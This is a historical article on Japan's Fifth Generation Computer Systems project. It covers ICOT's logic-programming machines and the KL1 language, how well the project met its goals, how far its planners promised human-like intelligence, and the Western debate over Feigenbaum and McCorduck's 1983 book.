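# Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and its portrayal as a bid for thinking machines

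## What the project set out to build

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project (FGCS) was a Japanese national research programme in computing that ran from 1982 to 1993. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) funded it, and the new Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo carried it out. Its researchers wanted a computer that would draw conclusions from stored facts and rules, using many processors at once and logic as its programming language. The papers that launched the project in 1981 also promised machines with some human-like intelligence, but ICOT's engineers worked to a plan for hardware, a programming language and a target speed.

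The name "fifth generation" followed the industry's habit of numbering computers by their components. Yuji Yamadori, a director at the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), listed the earlier generations in JIPDEC's *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993): valves in the first, transistors and diodes in the second, integrated circuits in the third, and the very dense chips of the day in the fourth. All four used the mathematician John von Neumann's design, in which a processor fetches instructions and data from a memory and works through them one after another. The fifth generation was to depart from that design, so its name referred more to a new organisation of the computer than to a new component.

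At MITI's request, JIPDEC set up a planning committee in 1979 with members from universities, government laboratories, manufacturers and users. About a hundred people took part and held well over a hundred meetings before the end of 1981. Koichi Furukawa, one of ICOT's senior researchers, recalled in the same issue that Japanese computer technology had by then caught up with the best abroad. Officials were debating whether national projects should stop chasing foreign products and take on riskier research that would contribute to world science. The committee considered five technologies: inference computers, machines for large databases, fast workstations, distributed computers and supercomputers for scientific calculation. By the end of 1980 it had settled the project's objectives, with inference at the centre, and it presented them to Japanese and foreign researchers at a conference in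 October 1981.

The committee proposed a prototype with 1,000 processors that would perform 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS), where each inference is a single step of deduction. It planned three stages over ten years, and MITI later added an eleventh year for evaluation and improvement. According to ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, planners decided the details of each stage only at the end of the previous one, and MITI had to negotiate the budget with the Ministry of Finance every year.

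| Stage | Fiscal years | Work | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | Basic technology, mostly for single processors | ¥8.3 billion |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | Small and medium subsystems, first parallel machines | ¥21.6 billion |
| Final | 1989–92 | Complete prototype, parallel software and applications | ¥24.3 billion |

### People and money

ICOT opened in April 1982 with Kazuhiro Fuchi as director of its research centre and about 40 researchers, most of them on loan. In *Progress on the project*, an account of a visit that April, Ahl (1984) counted 42: three from MITI, four from the telephone company NTT and 35 from eight manufacturers. ICOT's list of committee members and company guests includes people from Fujitsu, Hitachi, Matsushita, Mitsubishi, NEC, Oki, Sharp and Toshiba. The companies had lent their staff for three years, though more than half of the researchers planned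 to stay longer. The companies also supplied part-time help from about a hundred others, but no money.

The institute stayed small while the work around it grew. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) put the workforce at around 100 young engineers, which fits the institute alone. The staffing table in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) lists 90 ICOT members in fiscal 1991 and another 500 people at subcontracted companies.

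Ahl reported budgets of ¥470 million for the first year, ¥2.7 billion for 1983 and ¥5.1 billion for 1984, and converted them at roughly ¥230 to ¥235 to the dollar, which made the 1984 budget a little over $22 million. JIPDEC's table has the same figures except for the first year, which it lists as ¥400 million. For the whole project, Ishikawa gave ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, which implies a rate of ¥130 to the dollar. But the yen rose steeply during the project, and JIPDEC converted each year's budget separately, at ¥215 to the dollar for the years to 1985, ¥160 for 1986 to 1990 and ¥140 after that. Its yearly dollar figures add up to about $327 million. The same amount in yen is therefore more than a quarter larger in dollars at Ishikawa's rate, which affects comparisons with Western programmes.

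### Knowledge as facts and rules

The project called its subject knowledge information processing, meaning computing that draws conclusions from stored facts and rules rather than calculating or processing records, as a payroll program does. A knowledge processing program might use a dictionary and the rules of a grammar to work out the structure of a sentence. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes "logical inference using knowledgebases" as the kernel of all such processing, and Fuchi (1987), in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, explained inference as "the way of combining knowledge represented in the form of rules". ICOT's researchers expected the inference machine to replace the general-purpose computers of the time, and Fuchi told Ahl that the real effect would be on personal computers.

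Logic programming was the means. A logic program consists of statements, and the computer answers questions by deducing the answers from them. Prolog, which dates from 1972, is the best-known language of this kind, and ICOT started with it. A complete program can be as short as this:

```
parent(hana, kenji).
parent(kenji, yui).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The top two lines are facts. Hana is a parent of Kenji, and Kenji is a parent of Yui. The last line is a rule. Capital letters stand for unknowns, `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and", so X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. Suppose a user now enters the query `grandparent(hana, Who)` to find a grandchild of Hana.

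1. The system matches the query against the left-hand side of the rule. X becomes Hana, and Z becomes the unknown that the user called Who. Two smaller questions, or subgoals, replace the query: `parent(hana, Y)` and `parent(Y, Who)`.
2. Prolog works from left to right, so it takes `parent(hana, Y)`. The fact about Hana and Kenji matches, and Y becomes Kenji. What remains is `parent(kenji, Who)`.
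3. The fact about Hana does not match this subgoal, because Hana is not Kenji. The fact about Kenji and Yui does, and Who becomes Yui. No subgoals remain, and the system prints the answer: Yui.

The rule only defines what a grandparent is, without giving a procedure for finding grandchildren. The same three lines also work for the opposite query, who Yui's grandparent is.

Prolog also searches automatically. If we add a fact at the top of the program that Hana is also a parent of Taro, who has no children, Prolog tries Taro first in step 2. It finds no child, goes back to the point where it chose Taro, and tries Kenji instead. Logic programmers call this backtracking. In *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond*, Körner, Leuschel and colleagues (2022) count this automatic search among the features a language must have to be a Prolog.

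### The "bridge" and what crossed it

Knowledge processing and parallel hardware were separate research fields, but Fuchi and Furukawa started from the conjecture that logic programming was the "bridge" between them. Logic programming suits knowledge processing because a set of facts and rules is already a program. It also suits parallel hardware, since the order of the steps often doesn't affect a logic program's meaning. For example, if a query asks for a grandchild of Hana and a grandchild of some unrelated Ichiro, the two goals share no unknowns, so two processors can work on them at the same time without communicating. Ueda (2018), in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, still described the project's technical goal as knowledge information processing on top of a parallel computer.

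There was a reason to begin with a programming language, which sits between hardware and applications. Ringwood, in *Metalogic machines*, argued that designers who start from clever hardware risk building something that no style of programming can exploit, while those who start from applications may end with methods too slow for any machine. A language gives programmers and engineers a common target, so they can work on software and hardware at the same time.

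Prolog itself turned out to be a poor fit. The two subgoals in the grandparent rule share the unknown Y, so a processor that started on `parent(Y, Who)` before Y had a value would work through every parent in the database. Separate processors could instead follow the alternatives, one taking Taro and another Kenji, but each would need its own copy of all the values so far. Ringwood pointed out that the number of these branches grows exponentially with the depth of the search. Prolog's way of running programs suited a single processor with a single memory. It was also poorly suited to operating systems, which have to respond to events for as long as the machine is on.

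ICOT's researchers therefore looked at newer logic languages, including Keith Clark and Steve Gregory's Relational Language and Ehud Shapiro's Concurrent Prolog. Kazunori Ueda then designed a simpler one, Guarded Horn Clauses, which became the core of ICOT's own language, KL1. A KL1 rule has an extra part, the guard, which lists conditions before a vertical bar. When several rules match a goal, the system tests their guards, commits to the first rule whose guard it finds to hold, and drops the others for good.

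While matching a rule and testing its guard, the system may read the values in the goal but may not fill in its unknowns. If a value it needs has not arrived, the goal waits. In the family example, the processor with `parent(Y, Who)` would pause until the other processor had supplied Kenji, and the programmer would not have to write code to coordinate the two. Furukawa compared this to a ticket machine that takes the money and then waits for the passenger to press a button.

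KL1 gave up Prolog's automatic search. With Taro in the database, two KL1 rules could supply a child of Hana, and both would pass their guards. If the system commits to Taro, it finds no grandchild and cannot go back to try Kenji, so the query fails even though the facts imply an answer. Furukawa called this a serious drawback but accepted it because Prolog could not express concurrent work and because languages with built-in search seemed too complicated to run efficiently in parallel.

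Researchers at ICOT then developed programming techniques that restored much of the search Prolog had done automatically, though programmers now had to set it up themselves. One method, which Fuchi devised for a theorem prover, reverses the usual arrangement by treating the questions as the program and the database as the data. It works when the stored facts contain no unknowns, a condition that Furukawa thought most practical problems in planning, scheduling and circuit diagnosis would meet.

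After four years Fuchi and Furukawa judged their conjecture substantially confirmed. Fuchi's 1987 paper reports one encouraging result. A parser written in Prolog took 112.5 seconds to analyze an English sentence with five possible structures, and a newer one written in Guarded Horn Clauses took 1.75 seconds. The two parsers used different methods, however, so the speedup cannot be attributed entirely to the language. The conjecture also held only in a narrower form than the planners had proposed in 1981, because the logic that ran on the parallel machines was a restricted kind, without the feature that had first made Prolog attractive for knowledge processing.

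### What an "inference" was

One logical inference was one step of the kind in the family example, where a goal matches a fact or a rule, and it involved no human-like judgement. Reaching the answer "Yui" took three such steps. ICOT's usual speed test was a program called append, which joins two lists, and joining a list of two items to another list also takes three steps. An "inference machine" was therefore a fast processor for logic programs. At 100 million LIPS, it could answer the question about Hana's grandchild about 33 million times a second, but it could still derive only what its facts and rules already implied about families.

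Körner and colleagues call the change from counting calculations to counting inferences "a qualitative leap", but ICOT's own conversion makes it look more modest. Its 1992 demonstration guide, *Parallel Inference System*, equates 250 million KL1 steps a second with about 3.6 billion ordinary machine instructions a second, or about 14 instructions per step.

ICOT reached the lower end of its speed target. Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who had co-written the best-known Western book on the project, and his colleagues later put the speed at 150 million LIPS, which they noted was within the planned range. Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, agreed that the institute had met its goal of 100 million. Tärnlund, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, also put the speed at about 100 million and called the machines brilliant, but cautioned that these "may not quite be the original LIPS".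 The caution is fair, because a KL1 step does none of the bookkeeping that lets Prolog go back and try again. ICOT's guide gives 250 million for a full-size machine of 512 processors, a figure ICOT seems to have calculated from the speed of single processors.

The project did not reach the upper end of the range, 1 billion. In *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, Kahaner (1993) told American readers that Furukawa expected a machine the size of a large cabinet to reach it by about 2000.

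### What ICOT delivered

The first machines had one processor each. The Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI) was a workstation for logic programs, and its designers aimed to match the fastest Prolog system of the time, which ran on a DEC-20 computer. The PSI reached about 35,000 logical inferences per second (LIPS), beating the target, and ICOT had about a hundred made as a common research tool. A second version was roughly ten times as fast, and its cabinet was a sixth of the size. Engineers then linked the processors of these workstations into a parallel prototype, the Multi-PSI, on which ICOT's programmers learned to write KL1.

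The parallel inference machine (PIM) followed in five models because ICOT wanted to compare ways of connecting processors. PIM/p, for example, grouped them in clusters of eight with a shared memory, while PIM/m arranged them in a flat mesh. No single machine had the thousand processors planned in 1981. The largest design had 512, and JIPDEC's figures for all five models add up to 1,056. All five models ran KL1 and the same operating system, PIMOS, which ICOT's programmers wrote entirely in KL1.

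Peak speed mattered less than whether real programs would run faster with more processors, and the results varied. Uchida reported a speed-up almost proportional to the number of processors for several programs, especially MGTP, a theorem prover whose irregular searches are hard to divide up in advance. A program for routing the wires on a chip ran only 16 times as fast on 64 processors as on one, which made it about as fast as on a high-end conventional computer. Part of the difficulty was the delay in communicating between processors. Furukawa estimated that a basic operation took 10 to 100 times as long when it had to cross the network. Programmers also had to mark by hand which work should go to which processor, and mistakes in doing so could slow a program down but would not make its answers wrong.

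By the final stage, ICOT had more than 50 research themes, including about 20 parallel applications. One application aligned protein sequences. Another, a legal reasoning system called Helic-II, used the penal code and earlier cases to predict possible judgements in a criminal case. Feigenbaum's evaluation records that all the applications remained demonstrations and that no customer used any of them.

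In their *Preface* to an August 1992 volume of outside evaluations, Uchida and Fuchi announced that the prototype was complete and that ICOT would give its software away. By the end of 1994, more than 2,100 people had copied over 12,000 files. At first, though, the major programs ran only on ICOT's own machines, which hardly anyone else had. Stickel traced the problem to the choice of specialised processors, arguing that makers of mass-market chips could spend far more on improving them, and that those chips would eventually catch up even at tasks that suited them badly.

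Ordinary computers quickly caught up with the project's specialised machines. MITI funded a two-year follow-on project, at ¥1.3 billion a year, to move the software to Unix computers. Its main product was KLIC, which translates KL1 programs into C. Uchida reported that the single-processor version, released in November 1993, ran at 3.7 million logical inferences per second (LIPS) on a standard DEC workstation. One processor of the original project's PIM/p or PIM/m ran at between 300,000 and 600,000 LIPS, but it also had the overhead of working in parallel.

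## How far the Japanese plans promised artificial intelligence

In documents from the launch of the Fifth Generation project, two years before Feigenbaum's book appeared, the Japanese planners were already writing about machines whose intelligence would approach a person's. Western writers therefore did not add the artificial intelligence (AI) later, even though the project looks, from what ICOT built, like one about hardware and programming. The planners wrote detailed specifications for a computer that would run logic programs and set numerical targets for useful applications of AI such as translation and speech recognition, but they set no target for human-like intelligence and had hardly any plan for it.

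### The committee and its report

The fullest statement of the plans in English is JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981), published in the same autumn as the Tokyo conference. Tohru Moto-oka, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired the committee behind it. Fuchi, then at the government's Electrotechnical Laboratory, was a member and chaired its sub-committee on basic theory. He also belonged to a ten-member task group with Koichi Furukawa, Shunichi Uchida and Toshio Yokoi. All four contributed to ICOT's *FGCS'84 Proceedings for Press* (1984), so some of the people who made the promises also ran the research.

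The main paper at the October 1981 conference, Moto-oka's keynote, also presented the committee's findings. It is subtitled "Preliminary Report on Fifth Generation Computer Systems" and takes up about the first ninety pages of the proceedings, which he edited as *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*. Fuchi followed with a paper called "Aiming for Knowledge Information Processing Systems". The organisers then gave one day mainly to inference, knowledge bases and an "intelligent man-machine interface", and another to computer architecture. In March 1982, a month before ICOT opened, JIPDEC (1982) republished the report's summary for its foreign subscribers and kept its claims about intelligence.

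### A computer for logic programs

The committee proposed 26 research themes, half of them on computer architecture and chips. One was a logic programming machine, which would run an extended Prolog at first and a new logic language later. The personal version was to reach between 100,000 and 1 million logical inferences per second (LIPS), and the parallel version between about 50 million and 1 billion. The committee estimated that computers of the day reached 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS.

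It also estimated that a conventional computer needed 100 to 1,000 instructions for a single inference. On that estimate, the project's minimum target of 100 million LIPS equalled at least 10 billion ordinary instructions a second. ICOT later used a conversion of about 14 instructions per step, which reduces the equivalent to about 1.4 billion. Readers in 1981 therefore had reason to imagine a much more powerful machine than the target turned out to imply.

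The committee chose to store knowledge in relational databases, which keep facts in tables that a program can search and combine. A special machine with at least 500 processors would carry out these operations, and the finished knowledge base was to hold 20,000 rules and 100 million items of data. The planners also wanted a data-flow machine with 1,000 to 10,000 processors, in which each operation would start as soon as its inputs arrived. They expected chips with ten million transistors by about 1990.

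The planners were still considering architectures other than logic machines, including machines for functional languages such as Lisp, then the usual language of American AI research, and an improved version of the conventional von Neumann design. They meant to compare the candidates and combine the successful ones in later stages.

### Translation, speech and Go

The committee also called for "basic application systems" that would represent functions such as hearing, speaking, seeing and thinking, and it set intermediate and final targets for most of them.

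| System | Intermediate target | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 5,000 words | 100,000 words, 90% accuracy |
| Question answering | 2,000 words, 1,000 rules | At least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules |
| Typewriter that takes dictation | Several hundred to several thousand words | About 10,000 words, with automatic correction |
| Speaker identification | 50 to 60 people | Several hundred people |
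| Picture and image store | About 10,000 items | About 100,000 items |
| Go-playing program | Amateur "subgrade 10" | Amateur "grade 1" |

The Go ranks presumably mean tenth kyu, a casual player's level, and first dan, a strong amateur's. Human translators were to correct the remaining 10% of the translations, and the whole process was to cost no more than 30% as much as human translation. Question-answering systems would serve specialists in various professions, much as expert systems did.

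Behind these targets was a general scheme for conversing with a computer. With the machines of the day, a person had to describe a problem, model it and write a program before the computer could do anything. The committee wanted the computer to take over much of that work:

1. A user puts a question in speech, writing or pictures. The system uses its knowledge of language to work out the structure of the question.
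2. It uses the context of the conversation to work out what the question means. The result is still incomplete, because people leave things out.
3. It fills the gaps from its knowledge of the subject, infers an answer and stores anything new that it has learned.
4. It removes whatever the user would find obvious and turns the rest back into ordinary language.

Logic programming bears most directly on the third step. The others depend on language understanding, which the committee knew to be difficult. It acknowledged that machine translation research had declined after early confidence, and that AI programs still worked only with small vocabularies and narrow subjects. It gave three reasons: researchers lost interest once they had solved a problem in principle, computers were designed for arithmetic, and preparing the data took too much labour. The committee thought inadequate computers did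 the most harm, so it wanted to build a machine suited to AI early in the project and make it available to AI researchers.

This argument connects the hardware to the applications. If slow, unsuitable computers were holding AI back, then designing an inference machine was a way to advance AI. But the report offers little evidence that computers were the obstacle, and faster inference alone would not enable a program to work out what an ambiguous sentence meant.

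### Intelligence like a person's

The committee wrote in the summary that the new systems' intelligence would improve to "approach that of a human being". It also wanted computers to have abilities to learn, associate and infer "just like ours", so that they could clarify vague requests and reach new judgements of their own. Elsewhere in the report, it asked for computers that could handle matters of common sense without human instructions. In the section on chips, it wrote that advances in chip-making would allow computers quite unlike the existing ones to appear, "something similar to artificial brains".

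The committee expected robots in the 1990s to have senses and intelligence approaching a human being's and to work in space, in deep mines, on farms and in nursing. It also said the industry would have to take care that rulers did not use computers to govern people and that computers did not "turn against mankind". It expected better machine intelligence to help prevent "a runaway computer", which seems to mean one that a fault had put out of control.

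A reader could therefore reasonably conclude from these passages that Japan planned thinking machines. But most of them come from the parts of the report about social needs, general requirements and expected effects. The list of research themes is much more modest. It has no theme for common sense, only a general knowledge base "similar to common sense", which was to contain everyday words, sentence patterns, dictionaries and scripts (outlines of familiar situations). Learning is a final goal for the knowledge base system, but the list gives no measure of how much or how well the system should learn. In 1990 it would have been possible to check whether the project's translation program knew 100,000 words, but not whether the project had approached human intelligence.

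Some of the talk about brains came from foreign guests. At the conference's closing panel, P. J. Riganati of the US National Bureau of Standards said that large computer networks now had roughly as many elements as the human brain. In a light aside, Riganati mentioned a Robert Heinlein novel in which a computer becomes self-aware. JIPDEC printed these remarks in the same issue as the summary. Riganati added the idea of self-awareness, but the comparison with a brain was already in the committee's report.

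### Fuchi's own account

Fuchi was more cautious than the committee's report. In April 1984 he told Ahl that he had held "a very skeptical opinion of AI for a long time". He had been pessimistic and critical in response to the field's many optimists, though he had not thought AI impossible. He also considered some of the applications in Feigenbaum's book, such as larger catches for fishing fleets and better energy management, unrealistic for a ten-year project. But Fuchi's own committee had also suggested such applications, writing that fifth generation computers might help make farming and fishing productive enough for Japan to feed itself.

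Fuchi was more sceptical of forecasts and methods than of the goal. He told Ahl that researchers needed better hardware but also had to study thought processes, and that it was wrong to single out any one thing as the important one. The committee, by contrast, saw computer performance as the main obstacle. In another 1984 interview, which the computer scientist Brian Gaines quotes in *Sixth Generation Computing* (1986), Fuchi agreed that the design might draw on research into human thinking. He said people had searched for the basic operation of thinking for more than 2,000 years and had arrived at logic, which was the only solution available so far and was "rather similar to the way man thinks". Fuchi therefore saw a connection to intelligence in the project's logic-based computer, though he regarded logic as a rough and possibly insufficient model of thought.

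Fuchi took a similar position in an essay in Ray Kurzweil's 1990 collection, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*. He described the project's aim as a new design principle for computers and a return to predicate logic, the formal logic that Prolog is based on. But he also called the project closely related to AI and allowed the description "a computer with intelligence".

Fuchi restated the project's purpose in his keynote at ICOT's 1984 conference, "Revisiting Original Philosophy of Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project". According to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, an unsigned online history, he said it was neither an AI project nor an expert system project, though closely related to both. According to the same history, Fuchi complained in 1992 that the 1981 conference and early reports had created an exaggerated image of the project around the world, leading people to expect solutions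 to very hard AI problems and human-level translation within its schedule. He said the planners had removed machine translation and most pattern recognition from the practical goals before the launch.

This is a secondhand paraphrase, but part of the complaint is clearly justified. The committee had asked for 90% accurate translations that people would then correct, which is well short of a human translator's work. The decision to narrow the goals would also explain why ICOT's later machines look so unlike the 1981 vision. But the committee had announced most of the ambitious goals itself, so the exaggerated image was not simply a foreign invention. And if the planners had dropped translation before the launch, English-speaking readers had little chance of knowing it, because the summary that JIPDEC issued in March 1982 still listed systems for translation and for understanding speech and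 images.

Fuchi evidently remembered the project's ambition as well as the misunderstanding. In a New York Times caption from the end of the project, reproduced by San José State University, he recalled that critics had called it "too reckless" ten years earlier.

### What ICOT worked on

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", worked on giving programs common sense, the everyday knowledge that people rarely need to state. McCarthy (1983) recalled in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* that when he visited ICOT and asked who was studying the problem, the answer was "no-one". He was disappointed because he counted common-sense knowledge and reasoning among the project's goals. He thought they required fundamental discoveries that nobody could schedule, and he doubted that engineers on loan from computer companies for three years were the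 right people to make them.

The committee's report supports McCarthy's account of the goal, and its list of themes helps to explain the answer he got. McCarthy also called "knowledge information processing" a vague term that promised advances towards AI without committing anyone to a specific performance. That description fits the passages on human-like intelligence, but it is less fair to the plans for translation, speech and Go, where the committee committed to figures.

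Gaines went further, writing that the Japanese had heavily emphasized AI and human-computer interaction when they announced the project, but that ICOT's work involved "no direct research" on either. Its researchers had concentrated on fast Prolog machines and relational database machines. ICOT's 1984 press proceedings are consistent with his account. Apart from Fuchi's keynote and a general progress report, they consist of one paper on parallel and knowledge base hardware, one on basic software and two on the sequential inference machine.

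Still, "no direct research" is too strong. In the interview with Ahl, Fuchi said that ICOT's software work focused on semantics, the meaning of sentences, and that researchers were also working on translation between Japanese and English. They kept to well-defined technical subjects, where the dictionary could be small and few words were ambiguous. In his 1987 paper, Fuchi still described advanced translation systems as typical examples of knowledge information processing. By the end of the project, ICOT also had the theorem prover MGTP and the legal program Helic-II, which worked much like an expert system.

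Whether this counts as AI research depends on the definition. In 1981 the committee had classed language understanding, machine translation and theorem proving as artificial intelligence. By that standard ICOT did a fair amount of AI research, some of it after Gaines wrote. His source for ICOT's activities was a status report from 1984, when the first stage was only ending. He was more accurate about human-computer interaction, if the planners had indeed dropped most of the work on recognising speech and images. None of ICOT's language or legal programs answered McCarthy's question, because each worked within a narrow field where programmers could write down the relevant rules.

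Gaines made his remark while introducing a second Japanese plan, which the Japanese press called the "sixth generation". In January 1983 the government asked an advisory council to report on AI, and a sub-committee delivered its proposal in March 1985. The sub-committee wanted physiologists, psychologists, linguists and logicians to study human intelligence together, build a model of the brain's thought processes and find a formal way to represent common sense. Gaines noted that the intended applications were the same as the Fifth Generation project's but that the approach was "far more foundational". He also cited a report that MITI would spend $32 million over ten years on at least part of the plan, as an extension of ICOT's activities. Japanese officials and scientists were still pursuing human-like intelligence in the mid-1980s, and they evidently did not think that ICOT's existing programme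 would produce it.

### Japanese script as a motive

In *The Fifth Generation Fallacy*, the linguist J. Marshall Unger (1987) instead traced Japan's interest in AI to the difficulty of handling Japanese writing on computers. Japanese combines two sets of phonetic signs (kana) with several thousand Chinese characters (kanji), far too many for an ordinary keyboard. A typist can enter a word by its sound and let the computer find the characters, but many words sound alike. *Kikan*, for example, can mean a period of time, an institution or a return, each written with different characters. To choose correctly every time, the computer would have to understand the sentence. The reviewer Elliot Brebner wrote that the book exposed the illusion that enough computing power could overcome the handicaps of a non-alphabetic script.

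Parts of the committee's report support Unger. The first item in its picture of the future office is a system that processes Japanese "in a natural way". For one of the 26 themes, the committee set an intermediate target of a display unit for entering 3,000 to 4,000 characters. The final version was to convert kana into kanji and back, with some comprehension of meaning. The sixth generation proposal also lists this kind of conversion, alongside translation and question answering, among the main areas of language research up to then.

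But script can hardly have been the whole motive. Character input was one target within a single theme, and the committee gave many other reasons for wanting intelligent computers, including low productivity in offices and farming, an ageing population, energy shortages and the rising cost of software. The planned Go program also had nothing to do with typing. Unger's explanation better fits the committee's repeated complaint that computers handled numbers well but text, speech and images badly. Users everywhere could have made that complaint, but in Japan they met the problem even when typing an ordinary letter.

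## The argument of Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book

Many Western readers learned of the Japanese plans from *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*, which Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck published in 1983. They took over the planners' claims about intelligence with few changes and built an argument about national power on them:

1. Knowledge is replacing land, labour and capital as the main source of national wealth.
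2. Machines that reason will greatly increase what people can do with knowledge.
3. Japan has a coherent plan to build such machines and sell them to the world.
4. The United States leads in the technology but has no plan of its own.
5. The United States therefore needs a national effort, for its defence as well as its economy.

### The authors

Feigenbaum, a professor at Stanford, was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists to problems in a narrow field. He also knew Japan well. Stanford University's *Edward Feigenbaum's CV* lists a research professorship in Japan in 1979. In the Computer History Museum's *Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), he said that he travelled to Japan often and that his wife, the expert-systems researcher Penny Nii, was Japanese. He gave an invited lecture at the October 1981 conference in Tokyo. He had a commercial interest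 in expert systems as well. In *Edward Feigenbaum's Personal Comments on the Collection*, he said he had started IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, which both worked on them.

McCorduck was a science writer who had already written a history of AI, *Machines Who Think*. In *This Could Be Important* (2019), she recalled that Feigenbaum told her about the Japanese plans in early 1982 and that publishers bid for the book on 31 March, two weeks before ICOT opened. She wrote a first draft before she had been to Japan, and ICOT had hardly any work to report, so the argument began with the planners' documents and Feigenbaum's lectures.

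In an oral history published by the Computer History Museum (2013), Feigenbaum told the AI researcher Nils Nilsson that he had lectured on the Japanese plan all around the United States, so often that his doctor told him to travel less. He then gave the lectures again to McCorduck, who questioned him and wrote the book. They hoped to reach businesspeople, as well as the members of Congress and federal officials who would have to pay for research. By Feigenbaum's estimate, the book sold about 500,000 copies, including unauthorised translations.

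### Knowledge as wealth

In August 1984 the magazine *Creative Computing* printed a long extract from *The fifth generation*. In it, Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) described a new "wealth of nations" made up of information, knowledge and intelligence. They took the idea largely from the sociologist Daniel Bell, who had predicted a "postindustrial" society organised around theoretical knowledge.

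Feigenbaum and McCorduck's evidence was mostly about jobs. Nearly 40% of American workers produced food in 1900, but only 3% did by the 1980s. Labour economists expected manufacturing to shrink in the same way, from 25% of workers to 4 or 5% within fifty years, leaving most people in services and information work. The book also contrasted the oil-exporting countries, many of which had squandered their revenues and suffered high inflation, with Japan, which had prospered with few natural resources.

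The job figures show where people would work, not what makes a country rich. Farming, for example, employs few people because each farmer now produces so much. The figures do support the narrower point that if most people work in offices and services, a country can grow much richer only by making that work more productive. Feigenbaum and McCorduck thought reasoning machines would do this. They also conceded that people would still need food, energy and manufactured goods.

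### Machines that reason

Feigenbaum and McCorduck's confidence in such machines came from Feigenbaum's research. In the 1960s he and his colleagues built DENDRAL, a program that helped chemists identify molecules. It took a molecule's chemical formula and its mass spectrum, which records the fragments the molecule breaks into, and returned a short list of possible structures. Between 1966 and 1968 the team left the search method mostly unchanged and kept adding chemical knowledge, such as which structures were too unstable to exist. The answers improved with each addition. Feigenbaum told Nilsson the lesson was "in the knowledge lies the power", meaning that a program needed detailed knowledge of its subject more than a clever search method.

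Feigenbaum and McCorduck compared AI with the car industry in 1890, when a few hand-built vehicles were on the road. A car is about ten times as fast as a person walking, and a jet about ten times as fast as a car, and both had transformed people's lives. They expected the Japanese machines to raise the productivity of professionals and clerks by similar "orders of magnitude". They were more careful about the programs of the day, which they said could reason only "in some limited sense". DENDRAL fits that description, but it gives little reason to expect a tenfold gain across office work, much of which has no neat body of rules like chemistry's.

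John McCarthy made a similar objection in his review of the book for the magazine *Reason* in April 1984, which AI researchers also circulated on Usenet as *fifth generation* (1984). McCarthy agreed that expert systems had begun to produce results companies would pay for, and he expected them to become more important. But he doubted that discoveries about common sense could be scheduled, and this doubt applied to the book's forecasts as well.

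Feigenbaum was more optimistic about getting knowledge out of people's heads. He told Nilsson that he did not believe in "tacit knowledge", meaning knowledge that people use but cannot put into words. He said an interviewer could always uncover such knowledge by asking an expert about particular cases. His experience with chemists and doctors gave him some grounds for this. Common sense is harder to collect this way, because it covers almost everything and an interviewer would not know where to stop.

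Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist and well-known critic of AI, reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in October 1983. He recalled that two founders of the field, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, had written in 1958 that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that within the "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. By that account, Weizenbaum wrote, American researchers had nearly achieved Japan's ambitions 25 years earlier. He thought Japan would build remarkable hardware, though nothing radically ahead of American designs. He saw very little chance that the project would fully succeed if words like "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings.

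A failed forecast is a good reason to distrust a new one from the same field, but it doesn't prove the new one wrong. The situation had also changed since 1958. McCarthy doubted the book's timetable, but he thought the latest round of publicity for AI had "more new facts behind it" than earlier ones.

Weizenbaum also attacked Feigenbaum and McCorduck's claim that computers produce information and would take over producing the world's future knowledge. When a computer adds 2 and 5, he pointed out, it returns 7, and nobody can tell from the 7 which numbers went in. Computers transform information and usually lose some of it. Feigenbaum could have answered with a later Stanford program, Meta-DENDRAL, which worked out new rules of mass spectrometry from large numbers of spectra. His team published the rules in a chemistry journal. The information was already in the spectra, as Weizenbaum would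 have said, but the rules were new to chemists. They covered only one narrow class of compounds, though, and Feigenbaum told Nilsson he was disappointed that nobody had taken the work further.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck instead sent the magazine a joking letter at Weizenbaum's expense, which was printed with his answer (Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Weizenbaum). They complained that he had been attacking them in almost the same words for a decade, and made fun of his comparisons with Goebbels and Stalin. They also said he had missed the obvious satire in the "geriatric robot", a machine in the book that would care for old people and listen to their stories without getting bored. Weizenbaum, who had found the idea horrifying, answered that such a robot could and would be built, and that it fitted the world the rest of the book described.

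Weizenbaum also repeated a complaint about Feigenbaum and McCorduck's scholarship. They had written that the mathematician John von Neumann left a long argument that computers would never be intelligent. Weizenbaum knew of no such work and asked where it was, but they did not say in their letter. McCorduck later wrote that she had included the geriatric robot as light relief, and had restored it after an editor cut it. By 2019 she was defending the idea seriously, because there would be too few people to care for the old.

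### What the authors took from the planners and what they added

Feigenbaum and McCorduck's account of Japan's aims is often very close to the planning committee's, as a comparison of the extract with the launch documents shows.

| Subject | Japanese planners | Feigenbaum and McCorduck |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Learning, association and inference "just like ours" | The same, plus decisions, all once "the exclusive province of human reason" |
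| Trade | More "bargaining power" for Japan | "Distant leadership" of the world's information business |
| Product | A prototype to finish in about ten years | A mass-market machine, like Henry Ford's cars |
| Performance | Targets for speed, vocabulary and accuracy | No figures |
| Danger | Rulers using computers to govern people, or computers turning "against mankind" | America losing control of the technology |

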